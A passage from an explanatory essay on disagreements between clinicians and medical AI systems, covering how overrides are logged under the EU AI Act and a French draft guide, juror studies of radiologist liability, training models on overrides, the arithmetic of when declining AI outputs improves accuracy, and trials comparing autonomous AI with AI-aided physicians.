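| Item | In the wrist case | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Output and software version | Box on the radius, score 0.91, version 4.2 | Finding other patients affected by the same fault |
| What the doctor saw | Box appeared after she recorded her own reading, with no warning beside it | Judging whether she could have known better |
| Decision | Finding rejected, patient sent home without a cast | Connecting the disagreement to the care he received |
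| Reason (optional) | "No tenderness at that spot" | Adding information the software didn't have |
| Later outcome | Second scan after three weeks shows a fracture | Learning who was right |

The record needs a separate entry for what the doctor saw, because software often calculates more than it displays. If the region had scored just under the threshold, she would have seen no box. A reviewer who found only the score two years later might think she had ignored a warning.

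Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), who work at Altitude, a company with a clinical AI platform, describe a similar record for long-term care in *Learning from Disagreement*. It includes the patient's condition, the recommendation, the clinician's identity and response, the action taken, the payment contract and the later outcome. They want software to capture what the clinician did instead, since a rejection alone doesn't show what the clinician preferred. The record leaves out the software version and the display, which an investigator would need after an error.

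The hospital should keep the same record when a clinician accepts an output. If it records only refusals, it can't tell whether clinicians reject wrong outputs more often than correct ones.

### What the law and the French draft ask hospitals to log

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, providers must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26 gives deployers a similar duty for logs under their control. These duties start on the same dates as the other high-risk rules.

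A system log may contain nothing about the disagreement. A fracture detector can log that it analysed an image at 02:14 and found a fracture, while the doctor types "no fracture" into a different program. In Recommendation 9.2 of the HAS and CNIL draft, Renner and colleagues ask hospitals to record whether staff used AI, whether the professional took its results into account, and what she then decided. The software should also log the date, time, case, result and user of each analysis, and whether a professional had requested it. They advise hospitals to make sure their contracts give them access to these logs, even if the provider hosts the software.

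Under Recommendation 9.3, hospitals should keep the AI's reports, annotations and images in a dedicated section of the patient's file, marked with their source, for as long as the rest of the file. In French hospitals that is generally 20 years after the patient's last visit. According to Clubic, the final guide also says practices should keep AI results and the logs under their control.

The difference between six months and 20 years could matter in a lawsuit. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months, the legal minimum, would still have the detector's box, but perhaps no evidence of when the doctor first saw it. To keep that evidence, the hospital could copy the log entries about each clinical decision into the patient's file and delete the rest on schedule, since the GDPR doesn't allow it to keep personal data longer than it needs them.

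French professionals must report a serious incident with a medical device to the national medicines agency, even if they have already recorded it internally and whether or not anyone disagreed with the device's output.

### When only refusals need a reason

When a doctor's decision departs from the AI's result, a written reason can help the next doctor and protect the one who wrote it. Several similar reasons can also expose a fault in the software. Renner and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals may, where necessary, have professionals document any such decision and the medical or human reasons for it.

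Under the draft's disagreement procedure, doctors give reasons only when they disagree with the AI. If a hospital applied this to every output, a tired doctor could accept a doubtful finding to avoid typing an explanation. The hospital would also have explanations for refusals but not for acceptances, so its reviews would probably concentrate on the doctors who disagreed. Recommendation 9.2 is more balanced because it calls for recording the decision either way.

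Giving reasons takes a lot of time when recommendations are frequent. Singh and colleagues estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients responds to 400 to 600 recommendations a week, and they consider even ten seconds of structured input per recommendation too much. For 500 recommendations, ten seconds each would take about 83 minutes a week.

The table compares four rules for a clinician who refuses 100 of 500 recommendations. It assumes that typing a reason takes 30 seconds and clicking one takes three.

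| Rule | Time per week | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Typed reason for every refusal | 50 minutes | Accepting is much easier than refusing |
| One-click reason for every refusal | 5 minutes | Accepting is still slightly easier |
| One-click reason for every response | 25 minutes | Clinicians may click the first reason out of habit |
| Typed reason for a random 5% of responses | 12.5 minutes | Too few cases to say much about one clinician |

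For most hospitals, it seems best to ask for a typed reason on a random sample of responses and offer an optional one-click reason on the rest. The software should ask for the typed reason only after the clinician has responded, so that she can't avoid the question by accepting the recommendation. A hospital could sample more heavily where errors do the most harm.

Clinicians will give honest reasons only if they can do so safely. One reason a clinician might select, in an example from Singh and colleagues, is "not comfortable initiating". That would be useful to know about a nurse practitioner who has never started a certain drug, but he may not select it if his manager reads the list. Singh and colleagues also propose a dashboard that shows supervisors which clinicians have gaps in which fields, and whether the gaps are narrowing. The dashboard could direct training to people who need it,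 but it could also lead clinicians to accept more recommendations to look capable, which would make the data less useful for training people or software.

A hospital can reduce this pressure by agreeing not to use raw refusal rates in appraisals. Before it reviews a clinician, it should check whether the outputs she refused were correct and whether she accepted any wrong ones. It can't promise to keep the records private, however, because a court may order it to produce them.

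### How mock jurors judged radiologists

Fear of a lawsuit can influence a clinician's choice even if nobody at the hospital asks them to explain it. In a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*, Grayson Baird, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how potential jurors judge a radiologist who misses something AI found.

In one study, 1,334 American adults read cases in which a radiologist missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer and the patient's side sued. The five groups of participants differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found and whether participants were told its error rates. When the AI had flagged the brain bleed, 72.9% held the radiologist liable, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%, according to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology. If the groups were about equal in size, the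 true difference for the brain bleed, measured at 23 points, could plausibly be between 15 and 31 points.

Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told about the AI's error rates. When they learned that half of its positive findings were false, the share who blamed the radiologist for missing a flagged bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Another group considered a case where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed. Learning how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who blamed the radiologist from half to a third, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). If the AI seldom misses a bleed, jurors may conclude that this one was hard to see.

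A hospital should keep a record of the error rates it had measured for its AI tools by the time of each decision. If most sepsis flags on a ward were false, that record would help explain why a nurse who examined a flagged patient didn't call a doctor.

These results give radiologists a reason to agree when AI flags something. Medicine@Brown (2025) quotes Bernstein as saying that missing an abnormality the AI found could be legally worse than missing it without AI. The experiment didn't include a radiologist who followed a false alarm and harmed a patient with unnecessary treatment, so it doesn't show how jurors would weigh that error. But an extra scan usually does less harm than a missed bleed, so it probably leads to fewer lawsuits. Bernstein's 2023 experiment, in which AI results were kept, suggested the same pressure to agree.

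Bernstein's team then tested whether the way a radiologist works affects how jurors judge her. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports on 282 participants who read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a 50-year-old patient's CT scan, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, the researchers randomly assigned participants to read one of two versions. In one, the AI flagged the scan, and the radiologist then looked at it and judged it normal. In the other, she interpreted the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

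Participants sided with the patient significantly more often when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that each practice has to weigh the extra time it takes to read twice against the lower liability it should bring when the radiologist misses something.

Reading the scan first could therefore help her legally as well as clinically. But she can prove she did so only if the software saved her first reading with a timestamp. The same record could count against her if that reading was right and she then switched to the AI's wrong answer. Neither experiment tested how jurors would judge such a switch.

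Both studies asked people to react to short descriptions, whereas in a real trial expert witnesses would argue about the scan and jurors would discuss the case. AJMC notes that the 2026 study can't predict real outcomes, and that nobody knows whether a double read lowers liability when the AI also misses the abnormality. The results also may not apply in France, where judges decide malpractice claims without a jury. But fear of a verdict can change how radiologists work, even if courts would rarely reach that verdict.

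### Who should take the blame

Critics argue that a human in the loop can take the blame for a system she doesn't control. They call this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. The provider chose the detector's threshold and display. The hospital bought the detector and decided how many doctors would be on duty. The emergency doctor, whose name is on the report, controlled only the last minute of the process.

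Renner and colleagues explain that French law has no special liability regime for professionals who use AI, and that professionals remain fully responsible for acts carried out with its help. They are also responsible for how much autonomy they give the tool. If a hospital fails to install an update, this could count as a breach of contract and release the tool's provider from liability for the resulting harm.

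Misplaced blame can also make care less safe. If the doctor's insurer pays for every error, the provider has less reason to fix a misleading display. The doctor may start ordering scans defensively for every box the detector draws, even when she thinks a scan is unnecessary.

The usual reply is that professional responsibility requires a named decision-maker. A patient sent home without a cast needs to be able to ask why and get an answer from a person who considered his case. Without such a person, the hospital can point to the software and its provider can point to the hospital, much as SCHUFA and the lender did in the credit case. Renner and colleagues warn against such dilution of responsibility in the same recommendation that protects the practitioner's freedom to decide. A doctor who is accountable for a decision also has good reason to insist on making it herself.

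The reply is convincing about who should explain a decision, but that person shouldn't necessarily be liable for every harm. A doctor can fairly answer for what she knew and had time to check. If the detector's display hid that the software excluded children, the provider should answer for that, and the hospital should answer for a shift with too few staff to review the findings. The disagreement record can help a court divide responsibility this way if it includes what was on the screen. A record of only the AI's finding and the doctor's refusal would make her look like the sole cause of the harm.

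Another option is to compensate patients without finding anyone at fault. Renner and colleagues suggest considering this for future screening programmes in which professionals do not review every result. ONIAM, the French public body that compensates victims of some medical accidents, would pay for harm caused by the AI's errors. This would spare patients a long dispute, but someone would still have to investigate the error and correct the system.

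### How overrides can train a model

Developers can also use disagreements to improve the software. Singh and colleagues liken overrides to the data used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models. People compare two answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A clinician who replaces a recommendation with her own choice provides a similar comparison, and the hospital may later learn how the patient did.

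In their main example, the AI recommends starting a patient with heart failure on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%. The clinician instead refers the patient to a cardiologist. She could have several reasons, and each would require a different change.

| Source of the override | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient says he isn't taking his medicines, but the chart doesn't mention it | The data the model receives |
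| Judgement | An experienced doctor sees that potassium is too high | The model's recommendation |
| Workflow | The visit is too short to explain a new drug | Nothing in the model |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The model's information about local rules |
| Capability | The clinician has never started this drug | Support for the clinician |

Changing a recommendation provides more information than rejecting it. If a clinician keeps the drug but halves the dose, the model learns that the drug was right and the dose was too high.

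Counting every override equally can teach the model the wrong lesson. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians refer the patient because they lack experience with the drug, while 15 experienced ones accept the recommendation. The model could learn from the majority that referral is better and stop recommending a drug that works. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. Their remedy is to give more weight to capable clinicians:

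*Probability that a clinician prefers her action to the recommendation = σ(β × [value of her action − value of the recommendation])*

*β = β₀ + β₁ × capability*

Here σ converts any number into a probability, and capability ranges from 0 to 1. Training uses the first formula to estimate the values from clinicians' choices. It then multiplies each clinician's contribution by β again, so when the model gives the two actions equal probability, a response's weight is proportional to β squared.

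Whether this corrects the bias depends on the values the developer chooses. Suppose β₀ is 1 and capability is 0.2 for the 35 clinicians who refused and 0.9 for the 15 who accepted. With β₁ = 1, the refusals have a total weight of 50.4 (35 × 1.2²) and the acceptances 54.2 (15 × 1.9²), so the model narrowly favours the drug. With β₁ = 0.5, the weights are 42.4 and 31.5, and the model favours referral. The framework doesn't fix a value for β₁, and Singh and colleagues have not yet published results that test it.

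Measuring capability is harder still. The method rates clinicians as more capable when the model predicts their choices well. If the model is wrong about a group of patients, a specialist who keeps rejecting its advice for them could get a low rating, which would make her corrections count for less, while a clinician who accepts nearly all its advice could get a high rating. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose checking the finished model against patients' outcomes, and rejecting it if the actions it recommends are associated with worse results.

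The model's values also depend on the payment contract. Singh and colleagues argue that paying for good outcomes produces better training data than paying for each visit. But if a system recommends different care for the same patient under different contracts, the clinician should be able to see that on the screen.

### Why an override is not a correct answer

Developers can't treat every override as correct, because the clinician may be wrong. A model trained to copy the rejections in the ear study, for example, would have learned mostly mistakes.

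Outcomes can help identify such errors, but the hospital sees only what happened after the clinician's choice. If the patient she referred to a cardiologist is later admitted, nobody can observe whether the drug would have kept him at home.

Comparing patients whose clinicians accepted a recommendation with those whose clinicians overrode it can mislead. Suppose clinicians accept the recommendation for 100 patients, of whom 10 later go into hospital, and override it for another 100, of whom 20 do. Overriding appears to double the risk. But suppose severely ill patients have a 30% risk of admission and the others a 5% risk, whatever the clinician does. If 20 patients in the first group and 60 in the second were severely ill, these risks produce 10 and 20 admissions, so the difference comes entirely from how ill the patients were.

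Statistical methods can adjust for severity if the data include it. Singh and colleagues consider such methods essential and warn that without them a model could learn from confidently biased results. The methods can't reliably adjust for something only the clinician knew, such as that the patient wasn't taking his medicines. Her optional reason for disagreeing may be the only written record of it.

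Diagnoses are easier to check than treatments, because whether a wrist is broken doesn't depend on what the doctor decided. But if a patient is sent home without a cast and recovers without a second scan, the hospital may never learn that the doctor missed a fracture. A fair test would follow up a random sample of disagreements, including patients who have no further complaints.

Training a model on overrides can also make its mistakes harder to detect. Once the model stops making an unpopular recommendation, clinicians can no longer accept that recommendation, so no new data will show that it was right. The override rate falls and the system appears to improve. Singh and colleagues advise developers to monitor which recommendations have disappeared, compare them with guidelines and occasionally retest them on cases set aside for the purpose. They also warn that capable clinicians may share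 a bias, for example in how they treat patients from minorities, and that giving these clinicians more weight would then strengthen that bias.

Using overrides to find cases for experts to review is safer than feeding them straight into training. Reviewers could look at the image or chart without knowing whether the answer came from the clinician or the AI, and use later tests where these exist. This is slow and expensive, but the developer would then train the model on checked answers.

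This second use of patients' data also needs a legal basis. Entrevue reports that under the final French guide, agreeing to a recording of the consultation doesn't count as agreeing to its use for training AI. The same reasoning should apply when a provider wants to use a disagreement record for its next model and the hospital created that record for the patient's care. The record also contains the clinician's personal data, so the hospital should tell her too if it intends to share her refusals with the provider.

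## Whether the clinician should always have the last word

The freedom to decline an output, the protection of signed reports and the warnings beside results all assume that a clinician should make the final decision. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The clinician knows things about the patient that the AI system has no data on.
2. She can tell, often enough, when the system's output is wrong.
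3. Someone has to answer to the patient for the decision.
4. She can't act on what she knows, or honestly answer for the decision, unless she is free to decline the output.

If all four hold for every decision, the clinician should always have the last word. Studies can test the first two, which are about accuracy. The patient might need someone to be accountable for the decision even if software were right more often than any doctor.

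John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that physicians have to be in the loop (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. That same month, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued the opposite in *JAMA*, in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They think AI alone will probably do cognitive tasks, such as diagnosis and choosing treatments, better than doctors who use AI. They also expect that humans who step in to correct such a system will usually make its results worse, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

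### What the clinician knows

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical disagreement between a doctor and an AI system. A 75-year-old with kidney disease and a history of gut bleeding comes to the emergency department with sudden breathlessness and mild chest pain. A scan shows a small clot in a minor branch of the lung arteries. The AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, which stop clots growing but can cause bleeding. Dr Parker would rather give no drug and watch the patient closely. Clinical guidelines don't settle whether clots this small need treatment.

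Dr Parker sees that the patient is stable and hears that they are worried about blood thinners after a bad experience with these drugs. That worry is partly evidence about the risk of bleeding, which the software could use if someone entered it in the record. It is also a preference about which risk to take, which more data can't prove wrong.

The clinician's advantage in information could shrink if an AI system takes the history itself, because the system will then have a record of the bad experience too. Medical Economics reports that in 159 simulated consultations, physicians judged how well AMIE, a conversational system from Google, drew out patients' complaints. They rated it favourably 97% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors.

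Some clinicians have no such advantage. A specialist in another city who checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes may have the same image as the software and never meet the patient. Pozzi and colleagues name this kind of eye screening as one of the few uses in which an AI result can be used on its own. The first premise is therefore much stronger for Dr Parker than for the specialist.

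### How selective refusals have to be

A clinician who knows more than the system can still decline correct outputs. Suppose she and an AI system answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a wrist is broken. The AI is right in 900 cases and she is right in 850. Their errors are independent, so she is as likely to be right in the cases the AI gets wrong as in the others.

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong | Total |
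|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 765 | 135 | 900 |
| AI wrong | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The AI and the clinician disagree in 220 of the 1,000 cases. The AI is right in 135 of these and the clinician in 85. Suppose she declines 70% of the AI's wrong answers in these cases and 20% of its correct ones. She then corrects about 59 errors and introduces 27, so about 932 of the 1,000 cases end up right, more than either would have got right alone.

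If she declines 40% of both, she rescues 34 cases and spoils 54, and only 880 end up right. She has done better than she would have without the AI, but 20 more patients get a wrong answer than if nobody had reviewed its output. So the freedom to decline improves accuracy only if her refusals fall mostly on the AI's errors. When errors are independent, the clinician improves on the AI if:

*(share of AI errors declined ÷ share of correct AI answers declined) > (odds that the AI is right ÷ odds that the clinician is right)*

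Here the AI's odds of being right are 900 to 100, or 9, and the clinician's are 850 to 150, or 5.67. She therefore has to decline the AI's errors at least 1.6 times as readily as its correct answers. She declined errors 3.5 times as readily as correct answers in the first example, and equally readily in the second.

The required ratio rises as the AI improves. In the next table, the clinician's accuracy stays at 850, and she still declines 70% of the AI's errors and 20% of its correct answers.

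| AI alone | Ratio she needs | Clinician with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 900 right | 1.6 | 932 right |
| 950 right | 3.4 | 951 right |
| 980 right | 8.6 | 962 right |

Refusals that are valuable this year could therefore be harmful after two software upgrades, even if the clinician has become no worse at her job. She probably wouldn't notice, because she would still be catching errors.

Real physicians can fall short of the required ratio. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors answering questions about skin conditions declined 65% of CORA's wrong answers and 36% of its right ones, a ratio of 1.8. That would have been enough in the first example, but these physicians needed a ratio of 3.6, because CORA was right about 3.6 times as often as they were among the disagreements in which one side was right. The study's counts imply that CORA alone was right in about 87.5% of decisions, compared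 with 82.6% for the physicians who used it.

Assuming that the clinician and the AI make errors independently may overstate how useful she is. A faint fracture, for example, is hard for both to detect. If she also got 60 of the AI's 100 wrong cases wrong, instead of 15, she could catch only 40 errors. With the same refusal rates, she and the AI would together get 910 cases right instead of 932.

### AI alone against clinicians with AI

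*AI Consilium* (2026) reviews two of the trials that have compared language models working alone with doctors using them, both by Ethan Goh and colleagues. In the first, published in 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 76% for the doctors who used it, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). In the second, from 2025, GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about managing patients, but the doctors using it took longer and did not outperform the model alone.

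In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors used a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. The preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, reports that they scored 9.9 points higher than with conventional resources when the AI went first, and 6.8 points higher when they answered first. Their scores were roughly level with those of the AI alone, but not clearly above them.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, ran a larger study with a newer model. They built 100 cases from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Each of 101 American physicians wrote management plans for six of the cases. They had conventional resources for two cases, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for two, and any tool they liked for the other two. The researchers scored each plan against a list of actions that specialists had rated as helpful or harmful.

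Physicians with access to AI wrote better plans than those without, but leading models on their own scored higher still. Physicians who used the chat averaged fewer than two exchanges with it and often left out good recommendations it had given them. A physician can decline a recommended blood test by leaving it out of the management plan, perhaps because she never considered it, whereas declining a recommendation in a yes-or-no task means giving the opposite answer.

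The physicians still contributed something. If they had added every recommendation from the chat to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. A hospital could test a display that shows a doctor which AI recommendations are missing from her plan before she finishes it. She could reject each one with a click, but she would at least have seen it.

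The scoring may exaggerate the gap between physicians and AI. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated grader often counted an action as missing if a plan only implied it. A doctor who writes "treat as usual and review" could lose marks for steps she would take, while a language model tends to write everything out.

The same study also gives reasons not to leave the models unsupervised. In 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, the advice contained an error that could cause severe harm if followed unchanged. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a reviewer can easily miss in a well-written plan. But doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so imperfect advice may be better than none for a patient who can't see a specialist.

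### What reviews of many studies add

Medical Economics describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Working together improved results on tasks where people were better than the AI, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. This is what we would expect from the 1,000-case calculation if people decline too many correct answers. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of clinicians and AI did not outperform AI alone.

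*Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* contends instead that a growing number of studies show teams outperforming either partner alone, because software recognises patterns at scale and clinicians judge the whole situation. Both views could be right about different tasks. A team has most to gain when the clinician and the AI are about equally accurate but make different mistakes.

Epocrates notes that Emanuel and his co-authors exempt radiology from their argument because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. Having physicians work with AI looks promising for cancer scans but isn't proven. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found that clinicians caught 79% of cancers with AI and 66% without it. They also correctly cleared 87% of healthy patients with AI, compared with 82% without it. But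 the review found no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was better than 78% of them at telling normal from abnormal, but giving them its results did not improve their average accuracy because they gave the results too little weight. Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the cases on which it is confident and that clinicians read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure.

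The *JAMA* essay also has weaknesses. One of its authors runs Curai Health, which sells AI-based care, and another has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The essay sets aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Epocrates points out that the models behind the essay's own evidence are now outdated too. But newer models are more likely to strengthen the case for AI alone than to weaken it, so the age of its evidence is a poor reason to dismiss the essay's argument.

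### Written cases and real patients

A more serious weakness is that most of these results come from written cases, in which someone has already asked the questions, examined the patient and decided which facts to include. The essay acknowledges this. In one study it cites, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians who reviewed 302 of them. In another, a Microsoft system was correct about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

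A 2026 study in *Science* came closer to real care by testing a language model on patient records from a Boston emergency department. Researchers compared the model's second opinions with those of doctors for 76 patients at three stages of their visit, and the model did as well or better at each. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) that the model worked with the department's messy data. However, it received only text, not the images, sounds and body language that clinicians also use. In the paper's abstract, which MedicalBrief reproduces, the researchers call for prospective trials, which would follow patients from the start.

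One 2023 trial with real patients does favour letting software act. Medical Economics reports that people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose physicians adjusted it. Adjusting insulin is a good task for software because blood sugar readings soon show whether the last change worked. But the comparison group had ordinary care rather than doctors using the same AI, so the trial doesn't show whether a doctor's review would have made the results worse.

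Another study compared AI with doctors in virtual urgent care. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that the study covered only simple complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary, and that the doctors who judged the answers were not blinded. Even for these complaints, the AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation in 21% of cases, so a clinician would have had to see those patients.

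Scores for good reasoning also don't measure whether patients get healthier. Sumant Ranji responds to the *JAMA* essay in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, saying that decades of work on improving the quality of care give reason for caution. None of the studies described here shows that patients end up healthier when AI decides alone than when a clinician with the same AI has the last word. So there is good evidence that a human check doesn't always improve accuracy, but not yet enough to justify removing the check from most care.

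### Who answers to the patient

Pozzi and colleagues describe answerability as being able to reconstruct the reasons for a course of treatment and give them to the patient. Dr Parker can do this if she weighed the clot against the risk of bleeding, but if she had to follow the software, she could only tell the patient what it recommended.

But a person can be answerable without deciding each case. A laboratory director answers for thousands of automated blood counts without recounting the cells. Similarly, a named doctor could answer for an eye screening programme, including the choice of software, its threshold and the number of cases it misses. She couldn't explain from her own judgement why the software cleared a particular patient's photograph, but she could explain how often it errs, have someone look at the photograph again and correct any mistake.

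The third premise therefore supports having a responsible person, but not giving a clinician the last word on every output. The fourth premise holds wherever a clinician must answer for an individual decision, since it would be unfair to blame her for following advice she could not refuse. Even then, she doesn't always have the last word, because a patient who can decide for themselves may refuse the blood thinner whether the software or the doctor recommended it.

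### Systems that act without review

Some patients already get results that no clinician has reviewed. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania with CAD4TB, software that reads chest X-rays and can run in remote places with no trained reader on site. Its output determines whom the programme sends for further tests. In an early Tanzanian validation study, the software had an AUC of 0.84, meaning it gave a random patient with tuberculosis a higher score than a random person without the disease 84% of the time.

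Brown and Yamoah also discuss AI screening for diabetic eye disease in Zambia and symptom-checking chatbots in Ghana that people reach by mobile phone. They argue that patients in all three countries have no formal way to ask a human to check the result, and often don't know that software produced it. Their account relies on validation studies and deployment guides, so it doesn't establish how often patients are harmed or how individual clinics handle doubtful results.

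Brown and Yamoah propose that a patient or clinician should be able to have a professional review any autonomous diagnosis before anyone acts on it, and that health services should check for this before buying a system. Patients would also have to be told, in a language they understand, that a computer had analysed their data. Brown and Yamoah call these principles hypotheses that still need testing.

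A right to request review is a sensible minimum, and it would allow screening without review of every case. However, it mostly helps people who have a reason to use it. Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people, of whom 50 have tuberculosis. The software flags 45 of the 50, along with 95 healthy people, and clears the other 860. Five of those 860 have tuberculosis, but they are unlikely to request a review because the programme has told them they are clear.

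Checking a random sample wouldn't find most of them either. A radiologist who reread 10% of the cleared X-rays would look at 86 and find, on average, one missed case in every two rounds of checking. Over many rounds, this would show how often the software misses the disease, which the programme needs to know. But the five people would benefit more from clear advice to come back if they keep coughing.

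Whether such a programme is acceptable depends on what it replaces. If the nearest radiologist is a day's travel away, the alternative may be no X-ray reading at all. In their French draft guide, Renner and colleagues similarly distinguish AI that replaces a professional's work from AI that supplies care nobody was providing. They warn that skipping human review carries more legal risk when the software replaces a well-established practice.

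The draft considers screening without review of every case unlawful at present, but it sets out conditions to be met before France allowed it. Each hospital would need to organise care around the tool, set suitable limits for false alarms and missed cases, and track what happens to people who receive a false alarm. At national level, the draft calls for an organised screening strategy that doesn't widen inequalities in care, and for the views of the medical specialties and patients' representatives. These conditions are demanding, but they apply human judgement where it could help, in setting the error limits and monitoring the results. The draft gives no figure for an acceptable miss rate, which would have to differ between diseases.

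### Three rules for disagreement

Clinicians who review the software's output will sometimes disagree with it. Pozzi and colleagues examine three rules that other writers have proposed for these cases.

Under the first, the clinician defers to the AI. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens consider this reasonable when an algorithm has learned from the opinions of several experts and the clinician is no more confident than the algorithm. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue that, as far as knowledge goes, a doctor should align her verdict with a superior system's, though they worry that this would undermine patient-centred care. In the 1,000-case example, deferring gives 900 right answers. It also means that the patient with the clot gets a full dose of blood thinner, regardless of what Dr Parker has just heard about the earlier treatment.

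Under the second approach, the clinician may overrule the AI. Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the American Medical Association's principles both take this approach. Pozzi and colleagues object that such texts don't specify when overruling is justified, so a doctor can reject a reliable system just because they dislike algorithms. In the example, a clinician who always overruled the AI would get 850 cases right, while one who overruled it selectively could get 932 right.

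The third rule, from Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel, requires a second physician's opinion whenever the first physician and the AI disagree about a diagnosis. Two doctors can give each other reasons and share responsibility. If a second doctor decided the 220 disagreements and was right in 85% of them, 952 of the 1,000 cases would be diagnosed correctly. But disagreements are likely to be the harder cases, and colleagues with similar training share blind spots, so the second doctor may be right less often than that. The rule does better than deferring to the AI only if the second doctor is right in more than 61% of the disagreements.

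This rule is expensive because more than a fifth of cases need an extra doctor. It can also delay treatment that a patient with a clot may need soon, and the second doctor might suggest a third option, such as a clot-dissolving drug. When no colleague is available, another AI model could give the second opinion. Wu and colleagues found that combining models from different companies could reduce harmful errors if a strong model did the final review, but they tested this only on written cases.

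None of the three rules helps with the 15 cases in which the clinician and the AI are both wrong. The two give the same answer, so nothing prompts anyone to look again, and the agreement may make the clinician more confident in her mistake. A hospital can find such cases only by also checking some of the decisions on which the clinician and the AI agreed.

Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard protocol and want the clinician to work out why the disagreement arose. Dr Parker might take the recommendation as a reason to reconsider and settle on a short course of blood thinners. That could be a good decision, but not just because it lies between the other two. Even a short course exposes the patient to bleeding, which matters most if bleeding is the main danger, and it may be too little if the main danger is the clot.

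When a doctor on a night shift can't resolve a disagreement with the software, the cause of the disagreement suggests a workable default. If she has relevant information that the software lacked, her decision should stand. If both had the same image and the software has proved more accurate on local patients, she should get a second reading before rejecting its finding, or act on the finding if waiting would be dangerous. If they agree on the facts and differ only over which risk to take, as Dr Parker and the software may do, she should explain both options and let the patient choose.
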